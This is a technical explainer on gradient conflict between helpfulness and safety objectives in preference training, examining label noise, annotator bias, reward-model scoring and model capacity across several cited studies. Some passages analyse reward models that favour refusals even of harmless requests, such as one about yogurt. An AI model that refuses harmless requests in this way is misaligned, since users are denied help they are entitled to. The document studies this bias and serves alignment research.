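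**Shuffled objective names.** A researcher can also pool the helpfulness and safety examples, each with its own loss, and repeatedly split them at random into two groups, computing the cosine between the groups' gradients each time. If the real cosine is well below the shuffled ones, the two objectives have different gradients, but they may not conflict. Both shuffled groups contain the same mixture, so their cosine is usually positive. In the worked case it would average about 0.02 at a batch size of 64, so even gradients at right angles could have a cosine below it. To test for conflict, the researcher needs to check whether the average inner product over repeated independent batches is below zero by more than its standard error.

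## How much conflict can faulty preference labels produce?

Faulty labels can make helpfulness and safety gradients conflict when they would otherwise agree, but only some kinds of fault do this easily. Random label flips mostly make a gradient shorter and noisier, at least early in training. But labels that are consistently wrong about one type of response, such as refusals, can reverse the sign of the cosine between the two gradients, and larger batches don't correct this.

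### Kinds of label fault

Label noise includes random slips, systematic biases and unsettled preferences. A random slip, such as clicking on the right-hand response when meaning to click on the left, is unrelated to what the responses contain. A systematic bias depends on the content, as when an annotator picks the longer response as more helpful or marks every refusal as safe without considering the request. An annotator with no settled preference might well answer differently tomorrow.

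Annotators can disagree for good reasons, so not every disagreement is a labelling error. One careful annotator may judge an answer about drug doses safer than a refusal, while another judges it more dangerous. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate errors, such as misread instructions, from variation that reflects real ambiguity or different values. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and less than a quarter of those cases were pure error. An analysis of disagreements misses any error that all the annotators share, such as favouring the longer response.

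*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a case in which high agreement was misleading. UCLA researchers classifying violence on television focused so much on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Random flips

Take a pair whose first response really is better on the stated objective, and suppose the label is wrong with probability $e$. Weighting the Bradley-Terry gradients for a right and a wrong label by their probabilities gives the expected gradient at margin $m$:

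$$-(1-e)\,\sigma(-m)\nabla m + e\,\sigma(m)\nabla m = \big(\sigma(m) - (1-e)\big)\nabla m .$$

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive the same form for DPO in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. The expected gradient is the model's current probability for a response minus the label's probability for it, multiplied by a vector that is the same for every objective.

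At a margin of zero, the expected gradient is $-\tfrac12(1-2e)\nabla m$, compared with $-\tfrac12\nabla m$ for correct labels. Random flips therefore scale its length by $1-2e$, or 0.6 when $e = 0.2$, without changing its direction. Each individual label still produces a gradient of full length, so at this flip rate only 36% of the expected squared length comes from the mean gradient, and the other 64% is variance.

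If all margins are zero and each objective's labels flip at a constant rate, the cosine between the expected gradients doesn't change, but their relative lengths can change enough to harm one objective. For example, the earlier two gradients each have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.6, so a step using their sum lowers the safety loss by $0.4\eta$. If 10% of the helpfulness labels and 30% of the safety labels flip, the helpfulness gradient shrinks to 0.8 and the safety gradient to 0.4. A step using the new sum raises the safety loss, computed with correct labels, by $(0.48 - 0.4)\eta = 0.08\eta$.

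Random flips also create disagreement on individual pairs. If the correct helpfulness and safety labels always agree and each flips independently 20% of the time, the recorded labels disagree on $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of pairs. With one shared score, the mean per-pair cosine drops from 1 to 0.36. If the correct labels always disagree, the same flips raise the mean from −1 to −0.36. Random flips move the mean towards zero in both cases, and can change its sign only if more than half of one objective's labels are wrong.

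The picture changes as the model learns. The expected gradient is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

For $e = 0.2$ this is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Above that margin, the average gradient pushes the margin down, because each wrong label has a much larger gradient than each right one, so training in effect limits the model's confidence to 80%.

If the two objectives have different flip rates, this can produce gradient conflict between objectives that prefer the same response. With flip rates of 10% for helpfulness and 30% for safety, the push reverses at margins of 2.20 and 0.85 respectively. At a margin of 1.5, the coefficients of $\nabla m$ are −0.08 for helpfulness and +0.12 for safety, so the expected gradients on a shared score are exactly opposed. The only dispute is over how confident the model should be. (This requires enough similar pairs for the flips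 to average out. A model that memorises individual labels will have different margins on the right and wrong ones.)

### Errors tied to content

Suppose a reward model has two parameters. Raising $\theta_1$ raises the score of refusing, relative to answering, on every request. Raising $\theta_2$ does the same on harmful requests and the opposite on harmless ones. The margin $m$ is the refusal's score minus the answer's, and its gradient $\nabla m$ is $(1, 1)$ on a harmful request and $(1, -1)$ on a harmless one. All margins start at zero.

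The helpfulness pairs come from harmless requests, and their labels correctly favour the answer, so $g_H = (0.5, -0.5)$. In the safety data, 70% of the requests resemble the one for a poisonous gas, and the refusal is safer. The other 30% are questions such as which household cleaners must never be mixed, and the answer is safer because it may prevent an accident.

| Safety labels | $g_S$ | Length of $g_S$ | Cosine with $g_H$ |
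|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | (−0.2, −0.5) | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 30% flipped at random (expected gradient) | (−0.08, −0.2) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Refusal always marked safer | (−0.5, −0.2) | 0.54 | −0.39 |

The last two rows have the same share of wrong labels. Random flips shorten the safety gradient, while the bias towards refusals leaves its length unchanged and reverses the sign of the cosine. The same-objective baseline would not reveal this bias, because batches with the same bias produce similar gradients.

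A shared bias can hide opposition in the same way. Suppose two objectives have gradients of $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, where the second parameter controls how much the model rewards length. If both sets of annotators also favour longer responses, the gradients might become $(-1, -2)$ and $(1, -2)$, which raises the cosine from −1 to 0.6.

A small imbalance in preference labels can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, report that the preferred response is the longer one in 57% of their 7,220 pairs from HelpSteer2. DPO on these pairs shifted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards the longer responses. The expected length, an average of the two responses in each pair weighted by the model's probabilities, rose from 1,227 to 1,247 characters. When Liu and Yan removed the pairs in which the longer response won, it fell to 1,182.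 Longer answers are often more complete, so the 57% figure alone is not evidence of faulty labels. To find out whether annotators reward length for its own sake, a researcher would have to compare responses that differ in length but not in substance.

### How often are preferences unstable?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for annotators who rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. They found similar prompts by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They counted a person's two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

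By that rule, 35.7% of the 673 rating pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Someone picking ratings uniformly at random would be inconsistent 72% of the time. But four of the seven prompt pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of the children that a prompt targets. In the other three, both prompts make the same request in different words, and 29.2% of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

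The PRISM figures are harder to use. The main results give 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%). Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so some of the score differences in the other 71 may be justified. The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these concerned content on which nobody would have a real preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

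These are ratings rather than preference pairs. Instability matters most when two responses are close in quality. Suppose an annotator's rating of any response varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Independent ratings will put two responses in the wrong order about 24% of the time if they truly differ by 20 points, but less than 2% of the time if they differ by 60. Comparing responses side by side may be more reliable than rating them separately, but the same pattern should hold. A single flip rate for a whole dataset is therefore a simplification, because near-ties flip far more often than clear cases.

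Ghafouri and colleagues also found that PluriHarms annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency by the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with a random baseline for each participant to adjust for how that person uses the scale. However, a theme may contain both dangerous and fairly innocent prompts, so a careful annotator who tells them apart will have a high variance, while one who rates everything near 100 will have a low one. The baseline may remove some of this effect, but part of the 18.6% could come from discarding annotators who were better at telling prompts apart.

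Even a real shift of 13 points might not affect preference pairs, because an annotator who rates everything 13 points lower still ranks two responses in the same order. The shift matters more for labels that depend on a threshold, such as a safe-or-unsafe label for a single response.

### Separating error from disagreement

A gradient cannot show whether a minority of labels are mistakes or considered opinions. If 30% of annotators prefer the second response for good reasons, the expected gradient on that pair is $(\sigma(m) - 0.7)\nabla m$, the same as if 30% of labels were flipped at random. Telling the two apart requires information about who gave each label.

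*NUTMEG*, a statistical model by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), uses annotators' group membership for this. It assumes that each group, such as an age group, has one true label for each item. Each annotator gives the group's label with a probability that measures their reliability, and otherwise answers out of personal habit. The model estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' reliability together. For example, suppose annotators give their group's label 80% of the time and otherwise choose between two options at random. One label from a group is then 90% likely to be that group's true label, and two matching labels are almost 99% likely to be correct, even if another group consistently chose the opposite.

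Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one true label for everyone. A method like MACE can rate annotators as unreliable because they consistently hold a minority opinion. But NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, NUTMEG inferred its opinions with 92% accuracy from five labels per item, while a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15.

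On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on raw or conventionally combined labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. NUTMEG treats disagreement within a group as error and does not correct any bias that the whole group shares. If everyone in a group marks all refusals as safe, NUTMEG will record "safe" as the group's true label for those refusals.

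Ivey and colleagues did not apply NUTMEG to preference pairs or gradients, but a researcher could use it to compute a separate safety gradient from each group's inferred labels and compare each with the helpfulness gradient. If only one group's gradient opposed helpfulness, a single conflict rate for "safety" would hide a disagreement about what counts as safe.

### Informative and uninformative conflicts

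Vu and colleagues ask which labels are worth buying. Their method, OGC-DPO, selects 300 labels in each of six rounds. Each label compares two responses on one objective. The model being trained writes the responses, and reward models label them in place of human annotators. A pair counts as conflicting if the reward models score one response higher on one objective and the other response higher on another.

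Vu and colleagues call a conflict informative if it reflects a real trade-off and uninformative if the two responses are of the same kind. Each score difference below is the first response's score minus the second's, and a higher harmlessness score means a safer response.

| Request | Responses | Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address; declines | +10.09 | −45.38 | Informative |
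| A convincing phishing website | Declines and offers help with lawful data collection; only declines | +16.87 | −6.19 | Informative |
| A senator's home address | Both decline with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 | Uninformative |
| How to manipulate people's emotions | Both only decline | +1.98 | −2.62 | Uninformative |

The phishing pair is a doubtful example of a trade-off. Neither response helps with phishing, yet the one that offers a lawful alternative scores 6.19 points lower for harmlessness. Another plain refusal of the same request scored 7.06 points lower than the one in the table, so wording alone can change the score by more than the supposed loss of safety. The reward model may also have learned to penalise anything beyond a refusal, which would be a systematic bias like the one that reverses the cosine in the household-cleaner example.

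Uninformative conflicts can also have a large effect on the gradients. The simulated annotator favours the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score. For the two refusals to the address request, the helpfulness label is close to a coin flip. With the margin at zero, the expected helpfulness and harmlessness gradients are $0.06\nabla m$ and $-0.44\nabla m$. Their cosine is −1, but their inner product is only about a ninth as large as for the pair that includes the address, assuming that $\nabla m$ is equally long for both pairs. For the two refusals to the manipulation request, however, the labels disagree 83% of the time, and small differences in phrasing produce an inner product about two-thirds as large as the choice between revealing an address and withholding it does.

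To test whether conflicts are useful, Vu and colleagues ran a version of OGC-DPO that excluded all conflicting pairs and used the same budget on other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, with the largest drops on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is good evidence against discarding every conflicting pair. But the filter removed informative and uninformative conflicts together, so we cannot tell which kind was useful, and the reward models that supplied the labels also scored the results. Vu and colleagues argue that a model cannot agree with both labels on a conflicting pair, so it must have something to learn from at least one of them, but this is equally true when one of the labels is wrong.

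Liu and Yan found a similar drawback when they removed every pair whose preferred response did worse on a separate criterion, such as length or correctness. On four datasets, training on the remaining pairs produced only 7% to 41% of the improvement that ordinary DPO made in favouring the preferred responses.

The two studies also show how strongly the amount of disagreement depends on the source of the pairs and labels. Between 50% and 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF were conflicting. Liu and Yan found that the more helpful response had the worse safety score in only 2.5% of 73,907 pairs from the same dataset. OGC-DPO tends to select conflicting pairs and uses newly written responses, while Liu and Yan count pairs with equal safety scores as non-conflicting, so neither figure is a fixed property of helpfulness and safety.

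### Tests for faulty labels

The most direct test is to have careful annotators rejudge a sample of perhaps 500 pairs under clearer instructions. A researcher then computes the helpfulness and safety gradients with the old and new labels at the same parameters. Because the text is identical, sampling noise cannot explain a change in the cosine between the two gradients. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies for a related reason. If clearer instructions remove a disagreement, it probably came from the task's design rather than from annotators' values.

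Repeated labels give an estimate of the random flip rate. If two annotators flip independently at the same rate $e$ and agree on a share $A$ of pairs, then

$$1 - 2e = \sqrt{2A - 1}.$$

In HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, which gives a flip rate of about 25% and, at zero margin, a gradient half as long as correct labels would produce. This calculation treats all disagreement as error, so it probably overstates the flip rate. Asking the same person to label each comparison twice avoids counting differences in values between people as errors, but it misses any bias that the person applies consistently.

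Another test is to flip some labels on purpose and watch the cosine and the gradient lengths. At fixed parameters, the average result needs no random trials, because the gradient is linear in the labels. If $g$ is the safety gradient with the recorded labels and $\tilde g$ is the gradient with all of them swapped, flipping a random share $f$ gives an expected gradient of

$$(1-f)\,g + f\,\tilde g .$$

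At zero margins $\tilde g = -g$, so random flips only shrink the gradient until half the labels have flipped. Later in training, they can also change its direction. The researcher can then flip the same number of labels on one type of pair, such as those in which a refusal lost. If the cosine moves much further than it did under random flips, the measurement is sensitive to how annotators treat refusals. This test does not measure how many of the original labels are wrong, so it works best alongside relabelling.

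Length and refusal also need controls. A researcher can recompute the cosine on pairs whose responses are similar in length, and separately on pairs in which both responses refuse or neither does. If the gradients no longer oppose each other on these matched pairs, length or refusal was driving the conflict. The labels could still be correct, since refusing is safer on many requests. Relabelling the pairs that contain one refusal and one answer would help settle whether they are.

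Ghafouri and colleagues compare repeated ratings, and Ivey and colleagues add random labels to simulated data, but neither group measures gradients. Vu and colleagues compute a gradient for every pair to choose labels, but they do not report the cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients. None of the three studies compares safety and helpfulness gradients after relabeling preference pairs or injecting known flips.

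## When does conflict reflect a real trade-off between values?

Conflict between helpfulness and safety reflects a real trade-off only when no available response or model can do better on one without doing worse on the other. Without such a trade-off, sampling noise, faulty labels, a poor set of responses, or a model too small to tell similar requests apart can still produce a negative cosine. The case for a trade-off gets stronger each time researchers remove one of these causes and the conflict remains. None of the studies below removes all of them, and in several, removing even one makes the apparent conflict much smaller.

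### Too few responses to choose from

Consider the request for a poisonous gas again, with made-up scores for three responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the recipe | 9 | 1 |
| Only refuses | 1 | 8 |
| Refuses, and explains which cleaners never to mix | 5 | 9 |

If a dataset contains only the recipe and the bare refusal, the safety and helpfulness labels disagree on the only pair, and the cosine for one shared score is −1. Adding the explanation makes three pairs, with cosines of −1, −1 and +1, so the mean rises to −0.33. The +1 comes from pairing the explanation with the bare refusal, because the explanation is better on both objectives. The recipe is still more helpful than the explanation, so there is a real trade-off, but choosing the safest response now lowers helpfulness by 4 points instead of 8.

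On other requests, a better response can remove the trade-off almost completely. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a Llama-2-7B model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. When asked which animals the user could hunt for fun, the model listed game animals if all the weight was on helpfulness and declined to answer if it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. This third answer is nearly as useful as the plain list and arguably as safe as the refusal, but someone who compared only the plain list and the refusal would record a conflict between values.

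The way people collect safety data can hide answers that are both safe and useful. In HH-RLHF, the harmlessness labels record only which reply to avoid. A safe and useful reply enters the data only if the model happened to write one.

The wording of the prompt also affects which responses a model produces. Lee and colleagues add a description of each objective to the weights stated in the prompt. A version without the descriptions covered less of the extremes, even with the same reward models. The size of the trade-off a study finds therefore depends partly on how clearly the prompt asks for each quality.

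### Reward models that rank responses in opposite orders

The clearest evidence of real tension between objectives comes from comparing how reward models rank the same text. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model not yet optimised for any of the objectives and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The last column below treats the rankings as labels for one shared score and applies the $1-2q$ identity.

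| Data | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation | Mean per-pair cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 | −0.48 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 | −0.48 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 | −0.29 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.13 |
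| TL;DR, another quality scorer | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 | −0.12 |

A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so careless clicking cannot directly explain these figures, but the model can still be consistently wrong. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness scorer, which Lee and colleagues kept out of training, penalised the same refusals. When the first scorer gives the refusal a higher score than an answer about yogurt and the helpfulness scorer does the opposite, the disagreement comes from a fault in the first scorer.

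Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner dataset because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. If a clash of values caused the disagreement, the scorers should disagree more often on BeaverTails than on HH-RLHF, which mixes harmful and ordinary requests. But the agreement rates on the two datasets are almost identical, which suggests that the scorers disagree about something more general, perhaps whether a response gives details or declines.

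The scorers may disagree because each learned from only one part of HH-RLHF, either the helpfulness comparisons or the harmlessness comparisons. Two scorers trained this way can disagree on most pairs even though a single scorer can learn both sets of labels, as Bai and colleagues found when they trained one on the mixture.

It is also unclear whether the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If one is about yogurt and the other about poisonous gas, their ranking depends on the requests as well as on the quality of the answers.

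Disagreement between scorers also doesn't guarantee a trade-off between trained models. The last pair of scorers in the table disagreed on 56% of pairs. Yet models trained separately for each weighting of the two rewards had only slightly different results, and the model that reads its weights from the prompt wrote nearly identical summaries at every weighting. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two scores being almost independent, which leaves little trade-off.

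But a short Pareto front can also mean that a model never learned to vary its responses. When Lee and colleagues re-implemented MO-ODPO, another method that puts the objective weights in the prompt, its front collapsed on BeaverTails, even though the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers disagree on 74% of pairs there. They suspect the underlying model's responses were not varied enough. A short front is therefore weak evidence that two objectives are compatible, just as a low agreement rate is weak evidence that they conflict.

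### Room to move away from the reference model

A joint model can fall short of two single-objective models even when the objectives have nothing to do with each other. The cause is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt have helpfulness and safety scores with a joint normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of $\rho$. Training gives helpfulness a weight $w$, safety a weight $1-w$, and the drift penalty a coefficient $\beta$. The best model under this penalty raises the two average scores by

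$$\Delta_H = \frac{w + \rho(1-w)}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_S = \frac{(1-w) + \rho w}{\beta}.$$

If the helpfulness and safety scores are unrelated, training on either one alone raises that score by $1/\beta$. A model trained jointly on both with equal weights gains only $0.5/\beta$ on each. The gains are smaller because each reward counts half as much while the penalty on drift stays the same, not because the two values conflict. Halving $\beta$ restores the full gain on both, although the joint model then drifts further than either single-objective model.

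Lee and colleagues derive the same correction for a single model that ignores the stated weights. The correction divides the penalty coefficient by the number of objectives. Their fronts improved when they weakened the penalty, but they caution that these runs also allowed more total drift.

Even when scores do oppose each other, the formula predicts that training can improve both unless their correlation is −1. At $\rho = -0.65$, close to the correlation on HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone lowers safety by $0.65/\beta$, but weighting the two scores equally raises each by $0.175/\beta$, or by $0.35/\beta$ with the weaker penalty. Real scores are not normally distributed and have upper limits, so these numbers describe early gains better than those late in a long run.

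### Trade-offs across a dataset but not on any prompt

Suppose half of all requests are harmless and should get an answer, and the other half are harmful and should get a refusal. No single request poses a dilemma, but a model that can't tell the two kinds apart and answers a share $p$ of all requests will be right on a share $p$ of the harmless ones and $1-p$ of the harmful ones. Any gain on one kind is then an equal loss on the other, whereas a model that can tell them apart can be right on both.

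The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on HH-RLHF fit this description closely. XSTest, a safety benchmark, contains requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that contain alarming words. A reward model is correct when it scores the appropriate response above the inappropriate one. If it does not distinguish between the two kinds of request, its accuracies on them should add up to about 100%.

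| Reward model | Should refuse (%) | Should answer (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness pairs only, average of six models | 98.7 | 5.8 | 104 |
| Helpfulness pairs only, average of six models | 11.5 | 91.4 | 103 |
| Both, average of six models | 86.1 | 63.9 | 150 |
| Both, SmolLM2-135M | 69.7 | 66.1 | 136 |
| Both, SmolLM2-360M | 89.6 | 67.3 | 157 |
| Both, SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.1 | 68.1 | 166 |

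The single-objective models barely distinguish the two kinds of request. One favors refusals almost everywhere, and the other favors answers. The jointly trained model is somewhat less accurate than each of them on that model's best test, but much better overall. As the jointly trained SmolLM2 models grow from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on requests that they should refuse rises by 28 points, and accuracy on harmless requests also rises slightly. If the trade-off were fixed, the 28-point gain would have required a loss of accuracy on harmless requests.

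### The accuracy cost of joint training

Tanwar and Atanasova also measured accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, using three random seeds per model. They tested each single-objective model on its own kind of pair and the joint model on both kinds. The last column gives the difference between the joint model's accuracy and the average of the two single-objective accuracies.

| Model | Helpfulness only (%) | Harmlessness only (%) | Both (%) | Shortfall (points) |
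|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |

No pair in HH-RLHF is labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so one reward model can in principle fit every label, as long as it can infer from the conversation which kind of judgement applies. The shortfall is therefore poor evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness require incompatible responses. In SmolLM2, the shortfall shrinks from about six points to one as the model grows, which is what we would expect if limited capacity were the cause.

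GPT-2 large doesn't fit the pattern, possibly because its training was unstable. Its helpfulness-only version also did worse than GPT-2 medium's, and its joint accuracy varied far more between seeds than any other model's.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were less sensitive to the mix of data, which suggests the same. Neither study rules out a small trade-off that remains at any model size.

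Tanwar and Atanasova base their case for interference partly on a measure called behavioural retention. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the joint models got only 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This measure makes the loss look worse than it is. If one model always prefers refusals and another always prefers answers, every XSTest item will be judged correctly by one of them, even though neither has learned to judge the request. Retention then equals the joint model's accuracy. The published values are close to this. Retention was 86% and accuracy 86% on the requests the model should refuse, and 68% and 64% on the harmless ones.

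### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. In each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's training objective. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections overlapped by about 50% (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either). Random selections that took the same proportion of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30%. From this and two further experiments, they conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons.

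The overlap is weak evidence that the objectives compete, because both reward models start from the same pretrained network, and a neuron that was already very active there is likely to be selected in both. A more informative baseline would be the overlap between two helpfulness models trained with different seeds, or between a helpfulness model and one trained on an unrelated objective.

The first further experiment switched off the selected neurons. In the harmlessness-only model, this lowered accuracy on XSTest requests that it should refuse from 98.7% to 71.2%, and raised accuracy on harmless requests from 5.8% to 32.8%. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret opposite changes like these as a sign that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. But both accuracies moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Any damage that made the scores less informative would have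 this effect, and Tanwar and Atanasova report that the scores clustered more closely around zero afterwards.

In the jointly trained model, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons selected for only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Part of this difference arises because, at 50% overlap, the shared set is twice as large as either of the others. Even so, the joint model clearly depends on the shared neurons for both objectives, which is compatible with either cooperation or competition between them.

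The second experiment tests for a clash more directly. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the joint model. They scored a task +1 if the two sets of activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

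The result on harmlessness covers just eight tasks, and a second set of random neurons scored 0.00 on them, so chance may account for part of the gap. Opposite effects are also unsurprising when one source model scores refusals higher nearly everywhere and the other scores answers higher. A neuron that detects refusals would raise the score in the harmlessness-only model and lower it in the helpfulness-only model. A joint model can use the same neuron for both purposes if it first identifies the type of request.

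Shared neurons could therefore result from clashing values, limited capacity or ordinary reuse. A better way to distinguish these explanations is to enlarge the network while keeping the labels the same. The accuracy table comes closest to that test, and its results for SmolLM2 favour limited capacity.

### Objectives that mostly agree

Two objectives can agree strongly overall and still disagree on many pairs. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, they put $\arccos(0.7)/\pi \approx 25\%$ of random pairs in opposite orders. The mean per-pair gradient cosine is then about 0.5. Neither number is enough to tell whether there is a trade-off, because that depends on what happens on the pairs that the scores order differently.

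In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with a separate output layer for each objective on top of a shared network. Averaging the layers' outputs combines them into one model. One comparison covers the subset of pairs where the helpfulness and honesty labels favour different responses. The untrained model scores the same in this comparison as in the main one, so the researchers probably used the subset for training and left the test prompts unchanged.

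| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One output layer, pooled labels | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Merged weights of separately trained models | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Helpfulness layer | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty layer | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| Average of the layers | 0.612 | 0.353 |

With one shared score, the two gradients would be exactly opposed on each of these pairs. Yet the merged model and the averaged layers each improved on both objectives. Choosing between the helpfulness and honesty layers still trades about 0.015 on helpfulness against about 0.010 on honesty, but these differences are smaller than either layer's gains over the original model. Reward models did the scoring, so some of the improvement may reflect qualities that both models happen to reward.

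The model with one output layer got much worse on both objectives, and contradictory labels alone do not explain this. If each pair appears in the data once with each label, the loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$. This loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where DPO starts, so the model should have stayed close to where it began. Whatever its cause, the collapse is poor evidence that helpfulness and honesty are incompatible.

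### Pairs that favour every objective

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, try to remove conflict by changing the preference pairs. They call a pair *reward-consistent* if the preferred response scores higher than the other on every objective. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two scores disagree on at most that many pairs, because a pair also fails if the preferred response scores lower on both.

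Their gradient argument concerns methods that extend DPO with a margin for the second objective. A simplified version is enough to follow it. Let $m$ be the DPO margin between the preferred response and the other one, and let $d$ be the preferred response's lead on the second objective, which is negative if it is behind. With a positive constant $k$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m - kd)$. The gradient without the second objective, $G_1$, and the change from adding it, $\Delta G$, are

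$$G_1 = -\sigma(-m)\nabla m, \qquad \Delta G = -\big[\sigma(kd-m) - \sigma(-m)\big]\nabla m .$$

Their inner product is positive when $d > 0$ and negative when $d < 0$. The second objective therefore lengthens the gradient on a consistent pair and shortens it on an inconsistent pair. It never reverses the gradient, so training keeps favoring the preferred response even if that response is far less safe than the other one.

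Xu and colleagues claim that a pair reduces conflict if and only if it is consistent, but their argument covers only one pair at a time. Two consistent pairs can still oppose each other if the model confuses their prompts, as in the earlier example of the bleach and gas requests.

To test the idea, they trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then for helpfulness on different selections from UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to AlpacaEval's general instructions over those of the model before any preference training.

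| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| All original pairs | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent original pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent original pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |
| Consistent pairs that include new responses | 84.4 | 71.1 |

Filtering the original pairs protected safety but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset may have been too small. Training on fewer pairs would also change the model less, which by itself would preserve its safety, so a random subset of the same size would be a useful control.

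For the last row, the researchers sampled eight new responses to each prompt, added the original two, and chose the consistent pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. Compared with training on all the original pairs, training on these pairs raised the harmless rate by 28 points and lowered the win rate by only about one. Most of the apparent trade-off in this experiment came from which response pairs were available.

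When a model was trained on both objectives at once, using a mixture of safety and helpfulness data, new responses seem to have improved safety more than consistency did. The original pairs gave a harmless rate of 56.2% and a win rate of 71.1%. Another method samples new responses and pairs the one with the highest average reward with the one with the lowest, whether or not the pair is consistent. It reached 94.0% and 70.1%. Requiring consistency raised these to 96.3% and 77.0%, so it mainly improved helpfulness.

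Consistency judged by a reward model can also be superficial. In one example, a software developer asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's models. The new preferred answer includes a reminder to respect ethical guidelines and avoid illegal content. Xu and colleagues count the reminder as serving harmlessness, although the question was already harmless.

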